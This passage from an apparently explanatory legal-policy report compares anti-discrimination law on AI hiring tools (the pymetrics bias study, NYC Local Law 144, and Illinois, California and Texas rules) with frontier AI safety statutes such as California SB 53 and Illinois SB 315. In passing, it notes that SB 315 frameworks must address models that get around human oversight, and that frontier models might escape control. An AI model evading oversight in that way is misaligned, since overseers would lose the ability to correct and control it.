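The results differed when the study examined each position separately. It counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and it left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. About 10.6% of the positions it could assess had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% and 15%. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favored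 group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will look discriminatory by chance. The study used a standard correction for this, without which the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The study is still biased toward undercounting, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to assess.

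Pymetrics had tried to prevent this result by screening people with games that contained no obvious clue to race, and it aimed to remove bias from every model before use. The disparities suggest that good intentions and neutral inputs are not a reliable safeguard, although they don't show how much worse the models would have been without these steps.

The study also examined what happens when many employers depend on one vendor, a situation it calls an algorithmic monoculture. Applying to several companies did not always give someone several independent chances, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and different employers shared 42 of its models. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If rejections had been independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, that figure would have been roughly 3%.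 Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

To check that this pattern was unusual, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants failed everywhere they applied about as often as they would if each employer decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered entry-level US jobs and measured employer callbacks, while the pymetrics data covered many countries and levels of seniority.

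The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But when the simulation limited people to jobs similar to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

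Repeated rejection is not necessarily unlawful. Title VII prohibits discrimination by race or sex, for example, but not rejecting people simply because they play a game slowly. A person whom every employer rejects for the same arbitrary reason may have no claim unless that reason burdens a protected group.

The racial disparities are closer to a legal violation, but the study could establish only part of the first step of a disparate impact case. It had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it could not show whether business necessity justified using the tool. It also could not show whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory model available. The study covered only one vendor, whose games may produce different results from software that reads résumés, and it had no data on whom employers finally hired.

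### What New York City requires employers to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some of this measurement. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor check it within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

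The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can show, for example, that a tool disadvantages Black women even if its overall results for women and for Black applicants look acceptable. If a tool scores people rather than passing or failing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

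Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with the law and can continue to use the tool, although the published ratio gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

Bommasani and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the law. First, employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers them, and research has found that this limits its effect. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so a company may decide that it is exempt because its recruiters have enough say, and publish nothing. Second, official guidance lets an auditor use a vendor's historical data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. An auditor who followed that example with the pymetrics data could report a ratio above four-fifths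 for every racial group. The study recommends measuring each position separately.

Many positions attract too few applicants for a separate measurement to be meaningful. An auditor could report both the pooled ratio and the ratio for each position, and note which positions have too few applicants to assess. Publishing only the pooled ratio is simpler, but it can hide the disparities the audit is meant to find.

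### Correcting a disparity without discriminating

Title VII, as amended in 1991, prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If groups A and B differ by race or sex, an employer that discovers an impact ratio of 0.60 therefore cannot lower the passing score for group B alone until another 30 people advance and the ratio reaches 0.8.

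Discarding a test's results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci*, New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a lawsuit.

Changing the tool before anyone applies is usually safer. An employer can drop a game that has little to do with the job, train the model on a more varied group of employees, or compare several models and choose one that predicts well with less disparity. All applicants then face the same test and cutoff.

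Even this approach is open to dispute, because the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that a neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that chose between two models by comparing their impact ratios could be at risk. But employers have a reason to make that comparison, since an applicant can win at the third step of a disparate impact case by pointing to an alternative with less impact. Employers are in the strongest position when they can also justify the change by showing that the new model is at least as good at identifying people who can do the job.

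### How the tests differ in Illinois, California and Texas

States can forbid more than Title VII does, and their recent rules on AI differ most on whether a violation requires intent. The table applies each rule to the tool with the impact ratio of 0.60, assuming nobody meant to discriminate.

| Law | Is intent necessary? | Consequence for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No | Unlawful if the employer cannot prove business necessity or refuses a less discriminatory alternative |
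| Illinois Human Rights Act | No | Probably similar, but the AI provision does not mention a defense |
| California civil rights rules | No | Unlawful unless the employer has a defense; bias testing is relevant evidence |
| Texas AI act | Yes | The disparity alone is not a violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Not applicable | The employer must publish the ratio |

Illinois uses the broadest wording. *Public Act 103-0804*, which amended the state's Human Rights Act, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" because of a protected trait. It applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and generally covers employers with one or more employees. Failing to notify people that the employer is using AI this way is a separate violation, even if the tool does not discriminate.

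The Illinois provision does not mention business necessity. Read literally, it could make an employer liable for any tool with a discriminatory effect, even if the tool predicts job performance well. Illinois courts often look to federal cases when they interpret the Human Rights Act, so they may well allow the usual business necessity defense. An employer could also argue that an effect is "discrimination" only when the employer has no good reason for it.

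The drafting also leaves unclear whether the provision protects job applicants. It refers to the effect on "employees", which the act does not expressly define to include ordinary applicants. But the same sentence lists recruitment and hiring, and those words would have little effect if applicants had no protection. The amendment forbids using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes", but does not specify whether the employer must know that the zip code is standing in for race. That question matters to, for example, a delivery company that prefers drivers who live close to its depot.

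The effect test matters especially for age. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not outside job applicants, sue over disparate impact. If a warehouse operator's software rejected a 55-year-old outside applicant, the applicant would therefore have to prove under that statute that the operator intended to discriminate. Under the Illinois amendment, the applicant could instead argue that the software had a discriminatory effect.

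Instead of passing a new statute, California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations that apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to "automated-decision systems", which are computational processes that make or help make employment decisions. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025, and cover employers with five or more employees. They forbid discrimination through the use of such a system, whether by disparate treatment or disparate impact, and define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait.

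The California rules are more specific about evidence than the Illinois amendment. A court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. A lack of testing can count against the employer. The rules do not directly require a test, but they give employers a strong reason to run one and act on the result, since ignoring evidence of bias could look worse than never having found it. Employers must also keep the relevant data for at least four years, which helps a rejected applicant who discovers the problem late.

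The rules also address disability. For example, a game that measures reaction time may screen out people whose disability slows their hands but would not affect their work. An employer may have to offer these applicants another way to show they can do the job. An impact ratio would often not reveal this problem because disabilities vary so much that few applicants share the same one.

By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which passed in 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The Act expressly provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The ratio of 0.60 could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as a manager's email asking for a tool that will keep the workforce young.

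A violation would be harder to prove if the manager knew about the disparity and did nothing. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished between adopting a rule because it will burden women and adopting it despite that burden. If Texas courts follow this distinction, an employer could read an audit showing a severe disparity and keep the tool because it is cheap without violating the act.

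Under an intent rule, a company can know whether it is complying without calculating ratios for every job, and it has less reason to make decisions by race to improve those ratios. But the rule does not cover the most common way software discriminates, which is through patterns in past data that nobody chose. It covers deliberate discrimination, most of which was already illegal, although it applies to developers as well as employers. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a separate dispute over whether a vendor is liable under older laws.

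The Texas act does not replace those older laws. An employer in Dallas with 15 or more employees is still subject to Title VII, and the Texas Labor Code has its own provision on disparate impact. A rejected applicant could bring a disparate impact claim under either statute, even though the tool did not violate the state's AI act.

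## Legal basis and purpose: public safety and equal treatment

Texas can have both a labor code and an AI act because a state legislature needs no special authority to pass either. Frontier safety laws rely on the same general power. "Legal basis" can also mean the right a law protects or the part of the legal code that contains it, and safety and anti-discrimination laws differ more in these respects.

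### The power to legislate

Every US state can make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people, a power lawyers call the police power. A legislature can use it without citing a specific constitutional clause, as long as the law doesn't violate the state or federal constitution and federal law doesn't preempt it. Massachusetts used the police power to let towns require smallpox vaccination, and New York used it to stop labor unions from excluding people by race. The Supreme Court upheld both laws, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) and *Railway Mail Association v. Corsi* (1945). The same power gave Illinois sufficient authority to pass SB 315 and to add AI to its Human Rights Act.

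Every federal law must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on race discrimination in inns and theaters. It held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, restrains state governments and not private businesses. When Congress wrote Title VII in 1964, it therefore relied on the Commerce Clause, its power to regulate trade among the states. This is why Title VII defines an employer as someone "engaged in an industry affecting commerce".

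In 1972 Congress extended Title VII to state and local governments, this time relying on its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. That choice mattered because states are normally immune from private suits for money, and Congress can lift that immunity under the Fourteenth Amendment but not under the Commerce Clause. In *Fitzpatrick v. Bitzer* (1976), the Supreme Court let state employees recover back pay under Title VII. In *Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents* (2000), it refused to let them sue for damages under the federal age discrimination statute, because the Fourteenth Amendment did not support such a broad rule on age. If a state agency programmed its software to reject both Black applicants and applicants over 60, a rejected applicant could sue the state under federal law for pay lost because of race, but could sue for pay lost because of age only if the state consented.

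A federal frontier safety statute would probably rest on the Commerce Clause too, since developers sell access to their models nationwide. Congress has the power to pass such a statute but has not done so for political reasons. Unlike federal statutes, every EU law must cite the treaty articles that authorize it.

### The right behind the law

Equal treatment has a constitutional basis, but the federal Constitution offers limited help against a biased hiring tool. The Fourteenth Amendment does not apply to a private warehouse operator, and in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that disparate impact alone does not violate it. The equal protection guarantee can also be used to challenge anti-discrimination law, as in the case against Colorado's AI statute. Most federal protection against private companies therefore comes from statutes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and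 Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability* lists the main ones, which cover jobs, housing, education and programs that receive federal money.

Some state constitutions go further. Article I, section 17 of the Illinois Constitution gives everyone the right to be free from discrimination based on race, color, creed, national ancestry and sex in "the hiring and promotion practices of any employer". This right applies to private companies, and people can enforce it without any action by the legislature. Section 19 similarly protects people with disabilities. In California, article I, section 8 prohibits disqualifying anyone from a job or profession because of sex, race, creed, color, or national or ethnic origin. The California Supreme Court relied on that section in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990) when it held that sex discrimination violates a fundamental public policy, so an employee who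 loses a job because of it can sue for wrongful discharge as well as under the state's civil rights statute.

These provisions have gaps. None mentions age, so a 55-year-old rejected by the warehouse operator's software can rely only on statutes. The Illinois legislature can also make "reasonable exemptions" from section 17. In *Baker v. Miller* (1994), the state's supreme court held that the legislature could exempt small employers from the Human Rights Act and that their employees could not sue under the constitution instead.

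Frontier safety laws are not backed by a comparable right. California's constitution lists "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights, but courts have not read this as a duty to regulate dangerous technology. The federal Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private harm. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a county had no constitutional duty to protect a boy from his violent father, even though its social workers had received reports of abuse. Illinois residents could not get SB 315 restored in court if the state repealed it, whereas section 17 would still forbid employers to discriminate by race or sex if the state repealed the Human Rights Act.

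California's SB 53 rests instead on findings, a legislature's statements of fact and concern at the start of a statute. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. In its last finding, the legislature said it intended to create more transparency, but acknowledged that "collective safety" would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks they could foresee.

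A law based on findings depends more on the facts than a law based on a right. SB 53 would lose its justification if researchers showed convincingly that frontier models could neither escape control nor help anyone build a weapon. Under Title VII, hiring by race would remain unlawful even if it were proven to make companies more profitable.

### Where the statutes sit

Code headings and bill titles are not very reliable guides to whether a law is business regulation or human rights law. SB 53's main duties are in California's Business and Professions Code, and New York's RAISE Act is in the state's General Business Law, while Illinois's AI provision on discrimination is in its Human Rights Act. But the Illinois General Assembly gave the bill that amended the Human Rights Act the title "An Act concerning business". California's employment discrimination statute is in the Government Code, and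 Title VII is in the part of the federal code headed "The Public Health and Welfare".

Where a legislature places a new provision matters mainly because the provision inherits the procedures of the surrounding law. The Illinois amendment treats discriminatory AI use as a "civil rights violation" like any other, so workers can use the existing complaint process and the legislature did not have to design a new one. It only had to tell the Department of Human Rights to write rules on matters such as when employers must notify workers. SB 53 created a new chapter with no such complaint process. Someone injured by a frontier model cannot sue under that chapter but may have a claim under ordinary tort law, which lets people sue for wrongful injury.

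### The argument from purpose

The purposes of the two kinds of law suggest an argument for keeping them apart. No legislature has set it out in full, but it can be put in five steps:

1. A frontier model could contribute to a disaster that kills many people and costs more than its developer could pay. No court judgment afterward could put that right.
2. The law should therefore act before the harm, by making developers look for dangers and reduce them.
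3. Discrimination wrongs a particular person, whom an employer treats worse than others because of a protected trait or burdens with an unjustified rule.
4. The law should therefore forbid discrimination and give that person a remedy.
5. A duty to manage danger and a ban on unequal treatment require different kinds of proof, so the two need separate rules.

Safety law and anti-discrimination law require different proof in court. To show that a developer broke a safety law, a state proves that the company failed to do something the law requires, such as publish a safety framework or follow it. The state does not have to identify a victim. To show discrimination, an applicant needs a comparison with other people. A pathogen that killed 10,000 people at random would be a catastrophe but not discrimination, since protected traits would not determine who died. If a hiring tool rejects a woman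 because of her sex, she has suffered a legal wrong even if she finds a better job the next day.

Improvement also counts differently under the two kinds of duty. A safety regulator may reasonably be satisfied when a developer cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. But an employer that rejects a Black applicant because of race cannot defend itself by proving that it rejected ten for the same reason the year before.

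The third step fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. An impact ratio is a group statistic, like an accident rate, and a low one does not identify which applicants would have advanced under a fair test. The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency used a written exam as the first stage of promotion, and about 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that the overall promotion rate was 22.9% for Black candidates and 13.5% for white candidates. The Court still let the Black employees who had failed the exam challenge it. It held that Title VII protects individuals, and that fair treatment of a group does not excuse an unjustified barrier to one of its members.

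*Teal* supports the view that even disparate impact law protects individual people, and that statistics serve as evidence. It also applies directly to hiring software, which often screens applicants before a recruiter sees them. A company cannot assume it is safe from liability just because its recruiters later restore the balance among the people it hires.

The first step describes the worst disasters well, but not the much smaller ones that the legal definition of catastrophic risk also includes. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs safety rules. By that measure, 51 deaths, which would meet the definition, would be a loss of about $660 million. Google or Microsoft could pay that, or the $1 billion of property damage that also meets the definition. Money can't bring anyone back to life, but that is also true of a single death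 in a factory, which the law handles partly through compensation.

### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compares regulation, which acts before harm occurs, with liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. He identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

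Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the underlying mathematics. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm the accident would do. The total cost to society is then:

x + p(x)h

A company that always has to pay for the harm it causes faces exactly this total, so it has good reason to choose the level of care that is best for everyone. It will take too little care if the harm could exceed its assets or if victims might never sue, because either problem lowers what it expects to pay without reducing the harm.

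The table applies the four factors to mass harm and to discrimination in hiring.

| Factor | Mass harm from a frontier model | Discrimination by hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Mostly the developer | The employer and vendor have the data but may not have checked it |
| Could the company pay? | Not for the largest disasters | Usually |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if the cause is hard to trace | Yes, because few applicants can see the bias |
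| Which system is cheaper to run? | Probably regulation, as there are few developers | Unclear |

The best argument for regulating frontier models in advance is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save society $200 million on average. But a developer with $10 billion in assets could never pay more than that in damages, so the precaution would save it only $10 million on average, less than the precaution costs. Only a developer with at least $50 billion to lose would have a financial reason to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Regulation can avoid it because a duty to take a precaution applies however much money the company has.

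The largest companies have far more than $50 billion, so this argument applies less to them than to a newer developer. But a large company may hold its AI business in a subsidiary with fewer assets, and the parent would not automatically have to pay the subsidiary's debts. Competition makes the problem worse. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that leading labs face heavy pressure to outpace one another whatever the social consequences, and are unlikely to bear the cost of the harm their systems do.

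A developer might also escape a lawsuit because nobody can prove what its model contributed. After a biological attack, victims' families would have to reconstruct what the attacker learned from a model and what came from books or other people. If the attacker ran a downloaded model at home, there might be no record of the conversation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make proof easier by adapting a product liability rule that lets a malfunction itself serve as evidence of fault. That could help when an unsupervised agent steals money, but it would help less when a model works normally and a person misuses the answer.

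Shavell's reasoning favors liability over regulation when companies understand a risk better than the state does, because they can choose the cheapest effective precautions. Frontier developers know far more than any state agency about how their models behave, although governments may know more about weapons. Experts also disagree widely about how dangerous these models are, which makes it hard to write a precise safety standard. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this disagreement makes liability indispensable. Liability lets courts assess harm after it has happened, without relying on the estimates of possible harm that regulators have to act on.

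People who take frontier risk seriously disagree about how much to rely on liability. In *Lawfare*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law has an important but secondary role, and that if governments had to choose, they should probably prefer regulation. Gabriel Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people and do not pay for them. Weil is right about the problem, but for the largest disasters liability can solve it only up to the value of what the developer owns. Governments can also use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that this is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes avoid paying.

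### Applying the same test to discrimination

The second factor, the defendant's ability to pay damages, favors lawsuits in most discrimination cases. A rejected applicant may be owed a year's pay, which an employer large enough to use hiring software can usually afford. A software vendor is less able to pay, because it may be a small company whose tool affects applicants at hundreds of employers. Still, few discrimination claims would ruin a company as liability for a pandemic could.

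The chance of escaping a lawsuit is a much more serious problem. According to Shavell, liability works well when victims naturally notice the harm and its cause, because the victims then do the detecting. Pedestrians know when a car has hit them, but rejected applicants usually learn only that they were rejected. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website and can't see why the software refused, or whether it refuses a larger share of women than of men. The bank may not know either, so he concludes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden from both sides.

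The tool with the impact ratio of 0.60 held back 60 members of group B. Suppose each lost a chance at a job, and that chance was worth $5,000 on average, for a total loss of $300,000. Suppose also that the employer could have found and removed the problem for $50,000. If victims recover only one-twentieth of their losses, because most never learn about the bias, the employer expects to pay $15,000, so it would save money by not looking for the problem.

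Shavell's answer to this kind of problem is to raise damages. If victims recover in only one case out of 20, those who do recover should receive 20 times their loss, or $100,000 here, so that the company's expected payment again equals the harm. Title VII does not do this. A worker who proves disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but not punitive damages. Even for intentional discrimination, Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages together at $300,000 per person for the largest employers.

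The law reduces this problem in two ways. Courts can order a losing employer to pay the worker's legal fees, which makes small claims easier to bring, and workers can sue together. The Supreme Court made suing together harder in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), where about 1.5 million women challenged pay and promotion decisions that thousands of local managers had made separately. Applicants may find it easier when one model scores them all by the same method, because their claims then share a common question that the women's claims lacked, though someone must still discover the bias before they can sue.

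There is a strong case for testing hiring tools before they are used, based on the same reasoning that supports frontier safety law, which is that regulation should act before harm occurs. Anti-discrimination law is already meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court explained that back pay serves both to make victims whole and to push employers to examine their own practices. Employers have less incentive to do this when they expect not to be caught, and a testing requirement could partly make up for that.

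Testing would not remove the need for a ban or a remedy. An audit can find that a tool disadvantages Black women, but that finding does not get any of them hired. The two kinds of law still differ in purpose, though more narrowly. Both may need to apply early, but only anti-discrimination law also gives a particular person a legal claim.

Administrative cost is the least certain factor. Shavell notes that regulation costs money all the time, while lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs. But he also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. A regulator would have only a few companies to oversee for frontier models, but could have many thousands of employers to oversee for hiring tools. It could reduce that work by testing tools at the vendor, but this would help only to a degree, because Bommasani and colleagues found that a vendor's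 results can look acceptable until someone examines each position.

### Do safety laws act before the harm?

The argument's second step is that safety law should prevent disasters, but the laws that states have passed do less. Under SB 53, a developer could report a serious risk accurately, explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and release the model without violating the act.

*Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that audits and assessments are no substitute for legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. Drugs and nuclear power are regulated more strictly. In the United States, companies need Food and Drug Administration approval to sell a new drug and a license to run a nuclear reactor, and the burden of proof is on them. Some scholars want AI law to move in this direction. Arbel (2024), for example, favors a precautionary approach that oversees AI itself in advance rather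 than focusing only on its applications.

Disclosure can still prevent some harm. A developer has to look for dangers before it can describe them, and California forbids it to make materially false statements about them. A published framework may also make liability more effective. If a developer wrote that a safeguard was necessary and then skipped it, an injured person could use the document to argue that the company knew the danger and was careless. A published bias audit can help a rejected applicant in a similar way.

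California limits this benefit by letting developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish. It also exempts the incident reports and internal risk assessments they send to the state from its public records law. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company took the care the legislature relied on.

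### Kaminski's critique of risk regulation

If hidden bias calls for advance testing, a legislature might decide to manage discrimination as it manages catastrophic AI risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) warns that lawmakers who adopt the methods of risk regulation also adopt its assumptions. She has nonetheless argued for some risk regulation herself. The alternative, suing over AI harms, is expensive, and it is often hard to prove what caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it.

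One assumption behind risk regulation is that people will use the technology, so the task is to repair it. Kaminski discusses a recruiting program that Amazon began building in 2014 and trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had found that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and penalized graduates of women's colleges. Amazon abandoned it. Under a risk process, the company would more naturally have looked for ways to reduce the bias to an acceptable level, and might never have considered whether to use the program at all.

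Risk regulation also works best on harm that people can measure. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by the size of the loss, which requires a number for each. They can put a number on lost wages, but not on the humiliation of being turned away because of one's race or the loss of dignity in a decision that nobody will explain. Adding up losses across a population can also make a serious wrong to a few people look small beside a modest benefit to many.

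Kaminski's third objection is that risk regulation usually gives injured people nothing when prevention fails. They may have no compensation and no chance to contest the decision. Lawmakers also lose the lawsuits that would reveal new kinds of harm and help keep rules up to date. Kaminski found it odd that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act contained no individual rights, although protecting human rights was one of its main aims. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the final law as built on Europe's product safety regulation. A biased hiring tool can hurt people just as a defective toaster can, but its victims can also complain that it treated someone else better.

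These objections are strongest where a risk-management process replaces a legal right. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law. A bias audit that protected employers from lawsuits in the same way would leave rejected applicants worse off. The objections are weaker where testing adds to existing rights. Kaminski acknowledges that none of the laws she studied gave companies immunity from liability, and New York City's audit rule leaves Title VII claims in place.

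Leaving AI entirely to existing law also has drawbacks. Herbosch (2026) tested the EU's AI Act and a proposed US moratorium on AI regulation against anti-discrimination and liability law. He concludes that sweeping regulation and a hands-off policy each fail to achieve their own aims, partly because both fragment legal protection and make it less certain.

Kaminski's critique also applies to frontier safety law, although she wrote mostly about biased and faulty systems. She accepts that risk regulation is arguably well suited to preventing catastrophes, but warns that nobody can foresee or measure them all. She cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks, saying it could not quantify them. The chance that a terrorist will use a chatbot to make a pathogen is no easier to calculate.

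She also cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's warning about the "science charade," in which experts present policy decisions as technical ones. The four-fifths rule is a small example, because no statistical theory makes 0.8 the point at which a disparity becomes troubling. A frontier developer makes a much larger decision of this kind when it sets the threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Engineers can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, but how much help to tolerate is a political question.

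## How Illinois and other US states keep both kinds of law

Illinois regulates frontier AI safety and AI discrimination through separate statutes and agencies. On August 9, 2024, Governor Pritzker signed HB 3773, which added AI to the Illinois Human Rights Act. On July 6, 2026, he signed SB 315, the frontier safety act.

| | SB 315 (frontier safety) | HB 3773 (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Frontier developers, with most duties falling on large ones | Employers with one or more employees in Illinois |
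| What triggers the duties? | Training a frontier model | Using AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, hire an outside auditor | Avoid discriminatory effects, don't use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait, give notice of AI use |
| Start date | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2026 |
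| State agency | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Department of Human Rights |
| Who can sue? | Only the Attorney General | The injured person, after filing a charge, and the state |
| Remedy | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Damages, legal fees, civil penalties and corrective orders |
| What becomes public? | Frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits, but not incident reports | Notices to workers, but no bias test results |

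A warehouse operator that buys hiring software has no duties under SB 315, and a developer that just sells access to its model has duties under HB 3773 only toward its own workers and job applicants.

### What SB 315 requires

From January 1, 2027, Illinois will forbid large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and pay a share of the program's costs. The statement lists the company's offices, contacts and major owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own 50% or more. The agency will publish a list of the companies that file, so the public will know which developers accept that the act covers them, but not which of their models exceed the compute threshold.

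The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must describe the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. This duty starts in 2027, although the act doesn't require the framework behind those assessments until 2028. The gap should matter little to companies that already publish a framework under California's SB 53.

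The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must follow the framework it publishes. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because breaking its own framework can lead to a penalty, a developer has some reason to promise little.

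A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can report incidents too, but the state has to review only the developers' reports.

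### The outside audit

Latham & Watkins describes SB 315 as the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

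The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must explain the audit method, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the act's framework and disclosure rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

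The audit measures compliance rather than safety. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. If the developer tested for that ability and followed the framework, the auditor could report full compliance even if the auditor thought the threshold was far too high. The audit also covers only one section of the act, so it would examine the developer's plan for handling incidents but not whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline, which is in another section.

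### What a safety violation costs

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident, hire an auditor or follow the framework. They also include false statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. A penalty that size is unlikely to decide whether a company releases a valuable model, although a public lawsuit might worry investors and customers more than the penalty would.

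These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 315 sets no fine for those that don't. This omission weakens the incident rule in particular, because a small company's model could also injure people.

The emergency management agency can impose a separate penalty for registration violations without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that the company fails to file its statement or correct false information.

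### What HB 3773 requires, and the missing rules

HB 3773 governs the employer's use of AI, whatever model the tool runs on. The Illinois General Assembly defined AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives," how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model trained on past hiring decisions clearly meets this definition. A fixed formula that deducts ten points for age may not, because it infers nothing, but the Human Rights Act's general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

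The zip code ban may be broader than the rest of the AI provision. The text forbids an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect "or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Read literally, the second half would apply even without AI, for example to a recruiter who sorts paper applications by zip code to avoid hiring Black workers.

Employers must also give notice that they use AI in these decisions. The legislature left the timing, form and circumstances of the notice to the Department of Human Rights. The department announced draft rules on May 15, 2026, more than four months after the duty took effect (Illinois Department of Human Rights, *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)*, 2026).

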